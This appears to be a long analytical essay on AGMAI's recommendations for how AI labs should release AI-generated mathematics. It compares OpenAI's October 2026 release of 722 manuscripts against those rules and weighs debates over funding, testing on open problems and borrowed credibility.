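The classification of finite simple groups is a different kind of hard case, because people wrote the entire proof. Finite groups describe the symmetries of objects, and the simple ones are the building blocks of the rest, a little like primes among whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in hundreds of articles. The proof may be too long for any one person to grasp, but each part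 had an author who had checked it and could answer questions about it.

This arrangement failed at least once. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part depended on a long unpublished manuscript that turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 pages. A program would not have accepted the proof with that part missing. But the repair was possible because some specialists still knew what the part had to prove and which methods might work.

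AGMAI refers to "a mathematician responsible who fully understands the content". The classification of finite simple groups as a whole would fail this standard if one person had to meet it, but would pass if several people could share the understanding and the responsibility. The shared reading seems reasonable, since the standard would otherwise exclude one of the largest achievements of twentieth-century mathematics.

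### Nguyen's case for using what nobody understands

Timothy Nguyen, the Google DeepMind researcher who called understanding a luxury, used the classification as an example in his reply to the Fields medallists. Much of his argument also applies to AGMAI, although Proofs and Prompts published the reply three days before the group announced its formation.

Nguyen thinks that standards of understanding have always changed, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs. He compares hard problems to finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great intellectual effort and large rewards. People with no expertise can now do it with satellite navigation, and nobody misses the old methods.

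The group could reply that satellite navigation works because somebody understands it. The clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and without a correction, positions would drift by roughly 10 kilometres a day. Passengers can rely on the system without knowing this because engineers know it. Similarly, a mathematician who uses the classification without having read it can ask a specialist whether it still holds under slightly different assumptions.

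Aspirin is a better example of Nguyen's point that people can use a result before anyone understands it. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and millions of people benefited from it before John Vane first explained how it worked in 1971. Nguyen is surely right, and AGMAI assumes the same in its own rules, where it tells labs to publish first and support the work of understanding afterwards.

The main disagreement is about whether people need to do this work at all. If nobody understands a machine's proof, a mathematician with a question about it could still ask a machine, which may soon give better answers than any specialist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises this possibility in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could do many new things with them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human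 understanding central, unless one is happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models. Nguyen might be happy with that. AGMAI clearly isn't, but it states the importance of human understanding as a belief and offers no argument for someone who doesn't share it.

Nguyen and AGMAI are closer on what should happen next. He accepts that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and thinks this could usefully force people to decide what is worth understanding. AGMAI wants the labs to help pay the mathematicians who do this work.

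### Why a lab should pay

AGMAI makes labs responsible for ensuring that understanding follows when they publish substantial results without it, and says they should provide significant support, including money. It doesn't set out a full argument for this, but one can build an argument from the norms it describes:

1. Mathematicians get much of the value of a proof only after some of them understand it.
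2. Whoever publishes an important proof has a duty to start that work, by explaining the proof and answering questions.
3. A lab whose staff don't understand a proof cannot do this itself.
4. Someone who takes on a duty they cannot carry out should help pay for others to do it.
5. So a lab that publishes important proofs nobody understands should help pay for people to understand them.

Nguyen would question the first premise. The second describes how mathematicians already treat each other. When Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages in 2012 that he said proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, specialists spent years trying to follow them. Many complained that he wouldn't travel to explain his work. They expected him to give his time, though nobody suggested that he should pay his readers. A lab where no one understands the proof can't explain it to readers, and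 money is the obvious substitute.

A lab could object to the fourth premise by saying that its proofs are a gift that nobody has to read. This objection is fairly strong for one proof of an obscure statement, but weaker for hundreds of results on problems that people were already studying. Whether or not those people wanted the proofs, they have to do the work of finding out what the papers contain before they can plan their next project.

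Understanding the proofs will probably cost far more than the computing used to produce them. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 in computing, which gives a total of about $37,000 to $372,000 for the 372 problems in the October release, excluding the cost of training the model. If a postdoc needed six months to digest each result, at an illustrative $50,000, the total would be $18.6 million, at least 50 times as much. Many of the results won't deserve six months of anyone's time, but a few may need several people for years.

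AGMAI ties the level of support a lab should provide to the importance and complexity of what it releases, so a lab could save money by releasing less. Withholding significant results would violate AGMAI's first principle, that labs should publish such results as soon as possible, but the group cannot enforce either principle. A contribution based on how much a lab spends on mathematical research would avoid the problem, because the lab would owe the same amount whether it published or not.

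Money also can't immediately produce more specialists, because training them takes several years. Sooner than that, it can release a professor from teaching for a term, pay for a conference or employ a postdoc. The postdoc would also need future employers to value the work, and a hiring committee may prefer someone who proved a smaller theorem of their own. Harvard CMSA's October report addresses this more directly than AGMAI does, saying that the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are changing rapidly and that universities' incentives must change with them.

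### Who decides where the money goes

AGMAI's third principle is that understanding should develop in an "organic and community led" way, without direction from the labs. The group therefore wants labs to give money to existing nonprofits, which would choose among mathematicians' applications using their established procedures for awarding funds. José A. Alonso, who keeps a research notebook on computational logic, reviewed the recommendations in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026) and gives grants and conferences as examples of this support.

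Without this separation, a lab could pay people to study whichever theorems made its model look best. It might fund ten workshops on Navier–Stokes and none on a less famous result with a more useful method. It could also favour mathematicians who had praised its work, or avoid those who had criticized it. Scientific American describes a similar concern behind the Leiden Declaration, that companies may choose questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematicians. Independent funding can help mathematicians keep a say in how their field develops.

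An existing institution has some advantages over a new one. It already has referees, conflict-of-interest rules and a reputation to lose. It could begin work within months, and the lab wouldn't have to appoint anybody.

The lab would still decide how much to give, and whether to give again the following year. A nonprofit that came to rely on an annual gift might hesitate to fund a project likely to embarrass the donor, such as a study of whose ideas the model had used. A lab could also earmark its gift for a particular theorem, and so direct the research without choosing who received the money. The safeguard would be much stronger if labs committed several years of funding in advance and set no conditions on topics.

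### The request to stop testing

Before any of this advice, AGMAI noted that some labs test advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, which remain "inaccessible to the broader scientific community". It wrote that it did not endorse the practice and, in its most demanding request, asked the labs to stop.

The group gives little explanation beyond the word "inaccessible", which covers several problems. Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust* says that unreleased models give researchers at AI companies a significant advantage, and that this is shifting where mathematics happens. A student without access to such a model can't compete with it or find out whether it would solve her problem. Outsiders can check a proof from an unreleased model, but they can't run the model to check the lab's account of how it found the proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial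 Intelligence and Mathematics* had already warned that fast-moving technology was endangering the independent verifiability of proofs.

The request concerns proprietary models, not AI in general. A lab could comply by testing only models it has released, and anyone could then try those models on the same open problems. Many of the problems might be solved just as quickly, but mathematicians everywhere would have a chance to choose and solve them.

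Taken literally, the request may go further than the group intended. Labs have to measure what a model can do before they release it, and difficult mathematics is a convenient test. First Proof, for example, uses questions whose answers its organizers already know. For the second round, they required access and transparency from any company taking part, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. AGMAI presumably did not object to such tests, so it would have been clearer to ask labs to stop testing internal models on open problems.

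AGMAI can consistently ask labs to stop testing and also give them detailed instructions for publishing the results. Philosophers call duties of the second kind contrary-to-duty obligations, because they apply when somebody has already failed to do what they should. For example, someone who has broken a promise should apologize, though this doesn't make breaking promises acceptable. AGMAI also had a practical reason to give both kinds of advice. OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 problems before the group wrote anything, and a request to stop testing couldn't undo that.

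The group kept to this position a month later, when OpenAI announced a proof of another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that underlies particle physics. The company had let only five hand-picked physicists read it. *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (Lausson, 2026) reported on 27 October that AGMAI had asked OpenAI to publish the proofs without delay. Keeping them private would not have undone the testing, and it would have left everyone else who worked on the problem in doubt.

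A lab may prefer the second kind of advice, because adding citations is much easier than leaving famous problems alone. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *Statements* (2026) that OpenAI had ignored the request to stop.

### Juhász and the cure for cancer

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks people who want to keep AI away from open problems should explain why to the public. He deliberately named no opponents in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He was mainly criticizing proposals to ban AI-assisted mathematics or reserve certain problems for people, but his argument is also relevant to AGMAI's request.

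Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks, but who refuse because they value running experiments and the understanding they gain from it. He argues that nobody would accept this. He also argues that if solving mathematical problems has no value for the wider public, it's hard to say why the public should pay anyone to work on them, and if it does have value, excluding AI holds back the public good. He believes the problems matter, and points out that researchers have applied differential equations and topology to detecting and treating cancer.

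The group's best reply is that it asked for a delay rather than a ban. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in June, the request delays work on open problems by at most five months, after which everybody can use the model. A five-month delay would matter a great deal for a cancer drug, but seldom for a theorem in pure mathematics. Aaronson, who was enthusiastic about the October results, knew of no direct practical implications for any of them. One was a theoretically faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into frequencies, and he didn't expect anyone to use it soon. But he also thought that people who harped on the lack of practical uses didn't see how mathematics eventually advances science and technology.

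The analogy is also weak because a drug works on patients who know nothing about chemistry, while a theorem about differential equations cannot help treat a tumour until someone sees how to apply it. AGMAI wants labs to help pay for the search for possible applications too. Juhász assumes that the model produces a readable proof whose techniques other people can study and generalize. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but objects to preserving unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working, so he could support most of the September recommendations without changing his mind.

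His dilemma has more force if a lab never releases its model. OpenAI said on 21 September that it was still working out how to deploy its mathematical capabilities more broadly, and that responsible deployment mattered beyond mathematics. If it decided that the model was too dangerous to release and complied with AGMAI's request, nobody would use the model on advanced problems. AGMAI made no exception for this case or for problems with urgent applications. The partnerships that Harvard CMSA recommends could avoid this outcome, because a lab could keep control of the model while mathematicians guided what it worked on.

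### What equitable access would require

AGMAI ends its recommendations with comments on access to powerful models. In Alonso's account, it argues for equitable access so that science does not divide into a hierarchy. According to the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026), the group's view is that labs would help mathematics more if they simply gave all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. He liked the advice, including that the group first invited labs not to do the testing.

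Releasing a model to everyone on the same day would not by itself make access equitable. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a senior researcher affiliated with Lille University, listed her resources in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026). She has a permanent position, but not in the country where her family lives, so she was working in a temporary position and supporting herself through a competitive scholarship. She had no professional AI account. Tumpach thinks every mathematical paper should include a paragraph like hers, which would let readers see how far a result depended on tools that other people couldn't afford.

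What mathematicians can do with a model depends on computing power as well as access. With the same model and an ordinary premium subscription, a mathematician could have tried most of the October problems herself, but she couldn't have matched the Navier–Stokes effort. Equal access to a model would narrow the gap between her and the lab for results that need little computing power, but leave it almost unchanged for those that need a lot.

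Access to the models could help people understand proofs in a way that grants can't. A reader stuck on page 40 of a proof could ask the model that wrote it why a lemma is necessary, or have it work through a small example. The answer might be wrong, but she could check it against the proof, and she wouldn't have to wait for a specialist to reply.

The same access would let thousands of people generate proofs that they don't understand. Some would learn a great deal by working through the proofs, and others would post them without doing so. AGMAI asks only labs to pay for the work of understanding their results, so nobody would have that duty for a proof that a member of the public generated.

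## What OpenAI's October release followed and what it left out

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its internal model on 6 October 2026, a week after AGMAI posted its recommendations. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed some of the rules, applied several to only a small part of the release, and declined to stop testing its internal models on mathematics.

### What the release contained

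According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups, or families. The families correspond roughly to open problems and average about two papers each. Lance Fortnow catalogued 103 of them in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics.

One family concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers, a basic step in much scientific computing. For tables with n rows, the method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. The model proved that roughly n^2.25 steps are enough, at least for very large tables. Another family concerns colouring every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The model proved that five colours are too few. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough, so the minimum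 is six or seven.

Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, so Gowers's point that a model can find counterexamples by guessing doesn't apply to most of the release.

The release was also much bigger than the one OpenAI had described when it announced the group. On 21 September, OpenAI counted more than 100 solved problems. By 6 October it claimed full solutions to about 234 and partial results on most of the rest. OpenAI posted the papers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in folders with dates in their names. The folder for the paper on the zeros of the zeta function is dated 30 September, and the one for the paper on equations with solutions in fractions is dated 6 October, the day of the release. These dates may mark late revisions, but the collection had clearly grown while the group was working on its advice. OpenAI would have had to finish 103 manuscripts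 a day to prepare all 722 in the week after the recommendations appeared.

### The comparison, rule by rule

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt release | Published a week after the recommendations | Met |
| A scholarly archive that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub account and looked for alternatives | Not met |
| A record of later changes | Kept a public history of revisions and withdrawals | Met |
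| The model's name | Called it "an internal frontier model" | Not met |
| Prompts for each result | Published them for ten results | Partly met |
| A reasoning summary for each result | Published ten summaries | Partly met |
| Time and cost of each result | Gave an average in hours of ChatGPT Pro use | Partly met |
| Thorough citations | Left gaps and promised to do better in future | Partly met |
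| Readable papers | Published papers of uneven quality | Partly met |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Formalized many, with more to follow | Partly met |
| An account of how it chose the problems | Gave none in its announcement | Unclear |
| The number of failed attempts | Published how many problems it had tried | Met |
| Funding through existing nonprofits | Promised funding but named no amount or distributor | Partly met |
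| No testing of advanced problems on internal models | Said it would continue | Not met |

The items marked "partly met" were met to widely varying degrees. For example, OpenAI formalized a large share of the results but published prompts for fewer than 3% of them.

### An archive under OpenAI's control

GitHub stores earlier versions of files, and OpenAI added protocols for revisions and citations. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that the company withdrew three papers the day after the release and explained the gap in each one. Readers can therefore find out what happened to these papers.

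But the owner of a GitHub repository can delete it, rewrite its history or close the comments. People with downloaded copies could prove what OpenAI had changed, but a cited link to the original address might stop working. GitHub also belongs to Microsoft, which builds its own AI models, so even a GitHub account run by mathematicians might not fully satisfy AGMAI's rule.

The dated folder names may also have broken some links already, a smaller problem that a permanent identifier would prevent. The paper on solutions in fractions relies on two others, one of which has 7 October in its folder name. If OpenAI renamed that folder when it revised the paper in it, links from the first day stopped working on the second.

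OpenAI said it was still exploring "community-hosted alternatives" that met the group's guidelines. In the meantime, it could have used Zenodo, the archive that holds the Leiden Declaration. Zenodo can copy a GitHub repository and give the copy a permanent identifier. This would have put a dated copy of the whole collection outside OpenAI's control, though it wouldn't have given each paper its own identifier or a place for comments.

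### Ten prompts for 372 problems

OpenAI released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and Leech and colleagues found that only the same ten proofs came with prompts.

OpenAI says that most of the results came from a single prompt each. If it used a standard prompt and changed only the problem, someone who has read ten of the prompts may learn little from the missing ones, but OpenAI could also have published them with almost no effort. Readers could then have looked for prompts that departed from the standard wording, since a person is most likely to have contributed an idea to those results. At least the zeta paper needs an explanation of how it was produced, because OpenAI said that it did not come from the usual procedure.

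The missing summaries are a bigger loss, since nobody can work out from ten summaries what the model tried on the other 362 problems.

OpenAI also gave only its three-hour average for computing time, whereas AGMAI wanted the time and cost of each result. If 371 results took two hours each and the last one took 374 hours, the average would still be three hours, but a mathematician who wanted to try a similar problem would need to know how long that particular result took.

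The average also excludes failed attempts. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each problem on which it reported progress. At Leech and colleagues' very rough price of $100 to $1,000 per three-hour attempt, all the attempts together would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

OpenAI's August release shows how easily people can misread a cost that a lab doesn't break down by result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this as the most OpenAI had spent on each result, while noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives it as the cost of all ten, a tenfold difference.

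### Who improves the papers

AGMAI had asked labs to search the literature and rewrite their proofs before publication instead of leaving this work "to mathematicians afterwards". OpenAI promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases, and offered a procedure for correcting the papers it had just published.

Within three weeks, mathematicians were organizing their own revisions of OpenAI's papers. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *oai-math-revised* that the papers could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They had set up a public repository for improved versions and invited students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to contribute. They also asked for volunteers to review revisions in particular fields.

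OpenAI had little time after the recommendations appeared, which excuses some of the faults. A specialist may need days to decide whether a 60-page proof credits the right people. But rewriting is much quicker, and a company that had run about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes could probably have had models rewrite all 722 papers in a day. OpenAI may have done this and found the papers still hard to read. Under AGMAI's rules, it should then support the mathematicians who finish making them readable.

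The group would presumably also welcome what volunteers learn from the project. Rewriting a proof well requires understanding it, and a doctoral student may learn more from repairing a bad paper than from reading a good one. Volunteers also choose which papers deserve the effort, so the community keeps control of the work. It would be fairer if OpenAI paid for some of their time.

### Formal proofs and a sign error

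Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean certificates at 42%, which would be about 303 of the 722 manuscripts or 156 of the 372 problems, depending on which they counted. OpenAI said only that it had formalized "many of the proofs" and would add more.

In Fortnow's catalogue, a Lean badge means that the repository has a formalization for that family of papers. A family of three papers could earn a badge even if two of them had never been formalized in Lean. For anyone who wants to rely on a particular theorem, it is safest to check that theorem and anything it depends on.

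Fortnow quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository's documentation that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. One of the three concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem.

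A wrong sign can ruin a long proof. Suppose an argument needs two terms to cancel, so that A − A = 0. If the second term should have had a plus sign, the total is 2A, and every later step that relied on the total being zero is unjustified. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so the original argument almost certainly had not been fully formalized.

The folder for the paper on the Hodge conjecture is dated 18 September, so OpenAI had probably had the paper for more than two weeks before publishing it. OpenAI withdrew the paper a day after publication. This is some evidence for AGMAI's view that labs should publish quickly, because more people can look for mistakes once a paper is public.

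OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts in the first few days. According to 金融界, some of the revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected statements, clarified a paper's assumptions or dependencies, or updated a reference. Leech and colleagues describe all 14 as needing repairs, which could suggest that every one had a broken proof.

A company spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts, and said that OpenAI withdraws any paper it can't fix. That is a fair description of preprints, but someone who posts one can usually tell readers which step she is least sure about, while OpenAI could give only a general warning about hundreds of papers.

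Mistakes can also spread further in a collection whose papers rely on one another. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta paper. They can rely on it fairly safely, because it has a complete Lean proof and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The paper on solutions in fractions was less secure because it had two unconfirmed assumptions.

### Attempts and failures

OpenAI disclosed more about its failed attempts in October than it had before. When it published its ten results in August, Willison remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. In October it published the number of problems it had tried and an overview of all the results.

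Readers can use these figures to judge the unformalized proofs. The model made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems. If OpenAI's checks wrongly accept a proof for one in every 100 problems that the model can't solve, about 36 of the published results would be wrong, nearly all of them among those without a complete Lean proof. If the rate is one in 1,000, about four would be wrong. Nobody outside the company knows the real rate.

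It's harder to draw conclusions about mathematics as a whole from the success rate, because OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the 4,000 problems. A company that takes most of its problems from fields where its model is strong will get a higher rate than one that samples every field evenly. Leech and colleagues reported that the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI models. This shows that the model solved many prominent problems, but not how OpenAI selected the ones it tried.

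### Funding and the refusal to stop testing

OpenAI said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI-generated results, and would give details soon. It did not say how much it would spend or who would choose the topics. If the company chooses them, even a generous programme will break AGMAI's rule that labs should not direct this work. OpenAI's plan also allowed for results from other labs, which would make the programme look less like promotion of its own model.

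OpenAI also responded to the group's request to stop testing, though without mentioning the request. It wrote that it wanted to give scientists its best tools and was working to release the model responsibly, and that it was therefore important to continue evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences.

This is a reasonable argument for testing, since a lab can't build a good research tool without finding out how well it does research. But it doesn't show that the lab has to use thousands of open problems. OpenAI could learn a lot from private questions like First Proof's. The company might reply that ten such questions are too few, and that most would be too easy for a model that can settle famous conjectures. A private set of several hundred hard questions would answer both objections, but mathematicians would have to hold back a lot of finished work to supply it. Someone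 would also have to pay them, most obviously the labs.

### How much the group influenced the release

OpenAI would have done some of these things without AGMAI. Seven weeks before the group existed, the company published its ten August results with a Lean certificate and an account of the reasoning for each, along with an overall cost. According to noze, the files already included the comparator challenges and the formalization.yaml that AGMAI later asked for. In some respects OpenAI disclosed less in October. It published ten accounts of the model's reasoning both times, but the October release covered 37 times as many problems.

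The better evidence of the group's influence is what OpenAI did in October but had not done in August. It reported the number of attempts, set up a procedure for revisions, looked for an outside host and promised funding. The search for a host is the clearest evidence, because OpenAI said it wanted one that met the group's guidelines. The number of attempts is more doubtful evidence, because OpenAI had already published a success rate on a set of open problems alongside its Navier–Stokes proof, before the group existed.

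OpenAI may also have received unpublished advice from the group. It wrote that it had drawn on the group's "advice and public recommendations", which suggests that the two were different. The members might have told the company that GitHub was acceptable for a few weeks, or they might have objected to it strongly. AGMAI publishes its recommendations, but the confidentiality requirements Hairer mentioned could cover conversations about particular results, so outsiders can compare the release only with the public text.

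The published reaction from the mathematicians advising OpenAI was mild. Constantin reported that they called the release "the beginning, not the completion". This fits their recommendations, which treat publication as the start of a longer effort to understand the results.

### Releases since October

Later in October, OpenAI moved further from the recommendations by showing its Yang–Mills proof to only five physicists. AGMAI pressed OpenAI again after the October release by calling for prompt publication.

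New results were also superseding the October papers. In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which implies that all the zeros still in question have real part exactly 1/2. The zeta paper's limit of 7/8 follows from this stronger theorem. Anyone who had spent the month mastering the paper had still learned a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers survive a series of exclusions, but a nonprofit that had awarded a two-year grant to study the paper's theorem might have wanted to reconsider the grant.

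Two releases in early December offer a limited test of whether the labs had changed their practice. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the vectors of a space in a linear way, and the problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, must map some smaller closed subspace other than zero into itself. An internal model constructed an operator that does not. The Spanish site Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

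The five-page paper is signed by Anthropic's model Claude. If the researchers who confirmed the proof fully understand it, AGMAI's rules call for one of them to take responsibility for it and publish it in the ordinary way, which is a modest requirement for a paper this short.

OpenAI followed on 4 December with six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its internal model constructed spaces that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result has a Lean proof.

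Both companies formalized their main theorems, as AGMAI had asked and as OpenAI had already done in August. Both had used internal models on famous open problems more than two months after the group asked labs to stop. Specialists will need longer to judge the citations and the writing. OpenAI would find careless scholarship in six papers harder to explain than in October, when it could reasonably say it had hundreds to prepare.

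## Whether advising OpenAI helps mathematics or lends the company credibility

When OpenAI explained its October release, it named AGMAI as a source of advice but left out the group's request to stop testing. Someone who read only that explanation would have learned that a panel of mathematicians had helped, but not that it had objected to how OpenAI obtained the papers.

### Borrowed credibility

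Borrowed credibility is the trust a company gains from its association with a respected adviser, beyond what the association is evidence for.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will treat mathematicians responsibly, and then learns that it has consulted an independent panel. Suppose also that nine in ten responsible companies would do this, but so would six in ten irresponsible ones, because asking for advice takes little effort. The reader should now be 60% confident that the company is responsible. If she wrongly assumes that only one in ten irresponsible companies would consult a panel, she will be 90% confident, and 30 points of that 40-point increase will come from her mistake.

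Advisers can lend a company undeserved credibility even when they are unbiased and unpaid. Suppose a city consults an unpaid, independent engineer about a new bridge, and she advises it to replace some bolts and keep the bridge closed until June. The city replaces the bolts but opens the bridge in April and announces that she advised on its safety. Drivers then trust the bridge more than they should.

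The usual safeguards against bias don't solve this problem and can make it worse. An engineer known to take no money from the city lends it more credibility than one on its payroll. Similarly, OpenAI could describe AGMAI as "independent" in its September announcement, but could hardly have said that of its own staff. The engineer's best protection is to publish what she told the city, as AGMAI did, though this only helps with drivers who read it.

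OpenAI got some credit on the day it announced the group, before AGMAI had published any advice for it to follow. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that the company had probably realized it rushed out its Navier–Stokes result, and that the announcement sounded like "a good reset". However, Reece is only one blogger, and a company deserves a little credit for asking for advice.

### Hairer's argument for joining

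Hairer knew about this danger when he explained his decision on 22 September. He thought it would be very naive to expect the labs not to spin the group's statements, and said their publicity operation dwarfed anything nine mathematicians could manage. He also conceded that the labs could ignore the advice, and that whatever the group said would upset a sizable part of the profession. He joined anyway, for four reasons:

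1. Mathematicians who complain about how labs publish should answer when a lab asks how to do better, even if it asks in bad faith.
2. AI has already changed mathematical research profoundly, and refusing to talk to the labs won't make the resulting problems go away.
3. Turning OpenAI down without trying to engage would hand it an easy publicity win, because it could portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites.
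4. The medallists' statement, which he had signed, called on companies to act, so it would be hypocritical to avoid a chance to talk to one for fear of criticism.

These are all reasons not to refuse outright, but mathematicians could also have published detailed, unsolicited recommendations without becoming OpenAI's advisers.

### Buzzi's objection

Buzzi's comment that the labs could have hired academics themselves was also an objection to answering them at all. He thought they would have done so if they had been "interested in the slightest". Better instructions wouldn't help if the labs lacked interest rather than knowledge.

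Buzzi is right about citations. A doctoral student could have told OpenAI to credit earlier work, and the Leiden working group had given everyone that advice in June. His objection is weaker on whether to release a hundred proofs that nobody understands. AGMAI's own members were undecided about that when they started, so newly hired mathematicians probably wouldn't have known what to do either.

Public advice can also influence a company that already knows how it should behave. If an employee says that a paper needs more citations, a manager can overrule her without anyone outside finding out. Once AGMAI published the same advice, anybody could check whether OpenAI followed it. But the nine could have had nearly the same influence by publishing their recommendations as private citizens, and OpenAI could not then have called them its advisers. Agreeing to advise the company made it more likely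 to listen and gave them access to whatever it told them in confidence.

Buzzi also asked whether mathematicians would do better to organize themselves and work out what the new tools meant for them. Advising OpenAI seems to take little of the profession's time, since only nine people are involved, but it does take time from Vakil and Tillmann, who help to lead the profession's main societies and are unusually well placed to do what Buzzi suggested.

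### The Association for Human Mathematics

Hairer called refusing to talk to the labs on principle an "ostrich" approach. That description doesn't fit the mathematicians who have refused most firmly.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) announced its formation on 12 September, the day after the medallists' statement. Its main aim is to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". It has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies, which mathematicians can change without an AI lab's agreement. For example, a journal can require a human author who will answer questions about a proof.

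Researchers can join AHM from graduate level upward, and AHM publishes their names. According to AHM's *Members*, they pledge not to publish AI-generated text, even in referee reports and lecture notes. Their pledge not to work with commercial AI companies covers technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation and publicity. It makes no exception for unpaid work, so a member could not sit on AGMAI. Members also could not lend a company their names, because the pledge covers publicity.

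Members can also promise not to use AI models in their research. In early October, 532 of AHM's 808 members had done so. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reported that 654 of its 1,008 members had made the promise by 21 October. About a third remain free to use AI in their research, so AHM's members are more united in opposing the companies than in rejecting the technology.

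AHM also objects to cooperation for a reason that doesn't depend on what the cooperation achieves. It thinks the industry is harming society and the environment, and says "we strive not to be complicit." Someone can be complicit in a harm they could not have prevented, as a getaway driver is even if the robbers could easily have found another. Evidence that AGMAI had improved OpenAI's papers would therefore support Hairer's argument without fully answering AHM's objection.

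Mathematicians have influenced a company before by refusing to work with it. Gowers, now a member of AGMAI, started a protest against Elsevier in January 2012 by announcing that he would no longer publish in its journals or referee for them. Thousands of academics signed a similar pledge. Within weeks Elsevier dropped its support for a US bill that would have stopped federal agencies from requiring free public access to the research they funded.

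Elsevier depended on academics to write and referee its papers without pay. OpenAI still benefits from mathematicians' expertise, but its model can produce hundreds of papers without their help. The company has more difficulty obtaining the profession's approval. If a boycott works by withholding something the company needs, approval may be the most useful thing mathematicians can withhold, and AGMAI risks giving OpenAI that approval.

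Critics can also put pressure on people without joining them or breaking off contact. On 10 September, the blog Proofs and Prompts published an open letter about the Mathathon, a Caltech event, along with a response from the event. Six weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that early adopters of AI and their critics had found common ground over the Mathathon. The critics did not have to become the event's official advisers, though a university event is much easier to pressure than OpenAI.

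### Which choice gave OpenAI better publicity

Hairer compared joining with refusing outright. The mathematicians had already found a third option when they turned down OpenAI's proposed board and suggested an independent group. They could have gone further by declining any role and publishing their advice anyway. OpenAI would have struggled to portray them as luddites if they had sent it advice on, for example, how to organize Lean files.

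AHM's later refusal is a weak test of Hairer's prediction. OpenAI had little need to attack AHM's members as out of touch, because it could point to nine other mathematicians who were willing to talk. If those nine had also refused, OpenAI might have behaved differently.

His worry about hypocrisy applies only to people who signed the medallists' statement, so it can't explain why Gowers joined. Even for signatories, calling on a company to change doesn't usually create a duty to advise it. People who live beside a factory can demand that it stop polluting the river without offering to redesign its drains. The statement also listed action "in the mathematical community" before action by companies, so Buzzi could have quoted the same sentence to support his own proposal.

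### AHM's statement of 7 October

The day after the October release, AHM accused OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of the position taken by AGMAI, "from whom OpenAI has claimed to derive its legitimacy". AHM denied that the release advanced mathematics, called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Tao reposted the statement on his blog that day as a guest post by AHM (2026), which brought it to many more readers. He had also reposted Hairer's defence of the group two weeks earlier, so he wasn't necessarily endorsing either piece.

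AHM exaggerated OpenAI's claim. The company said it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its advice, not that its legitimacy came from the group. But a company can gain credibility from an advisory group without making a false claim, and OpenAI's silence about the request to stop testing supports AHM's complaint better than anything the company wrote.

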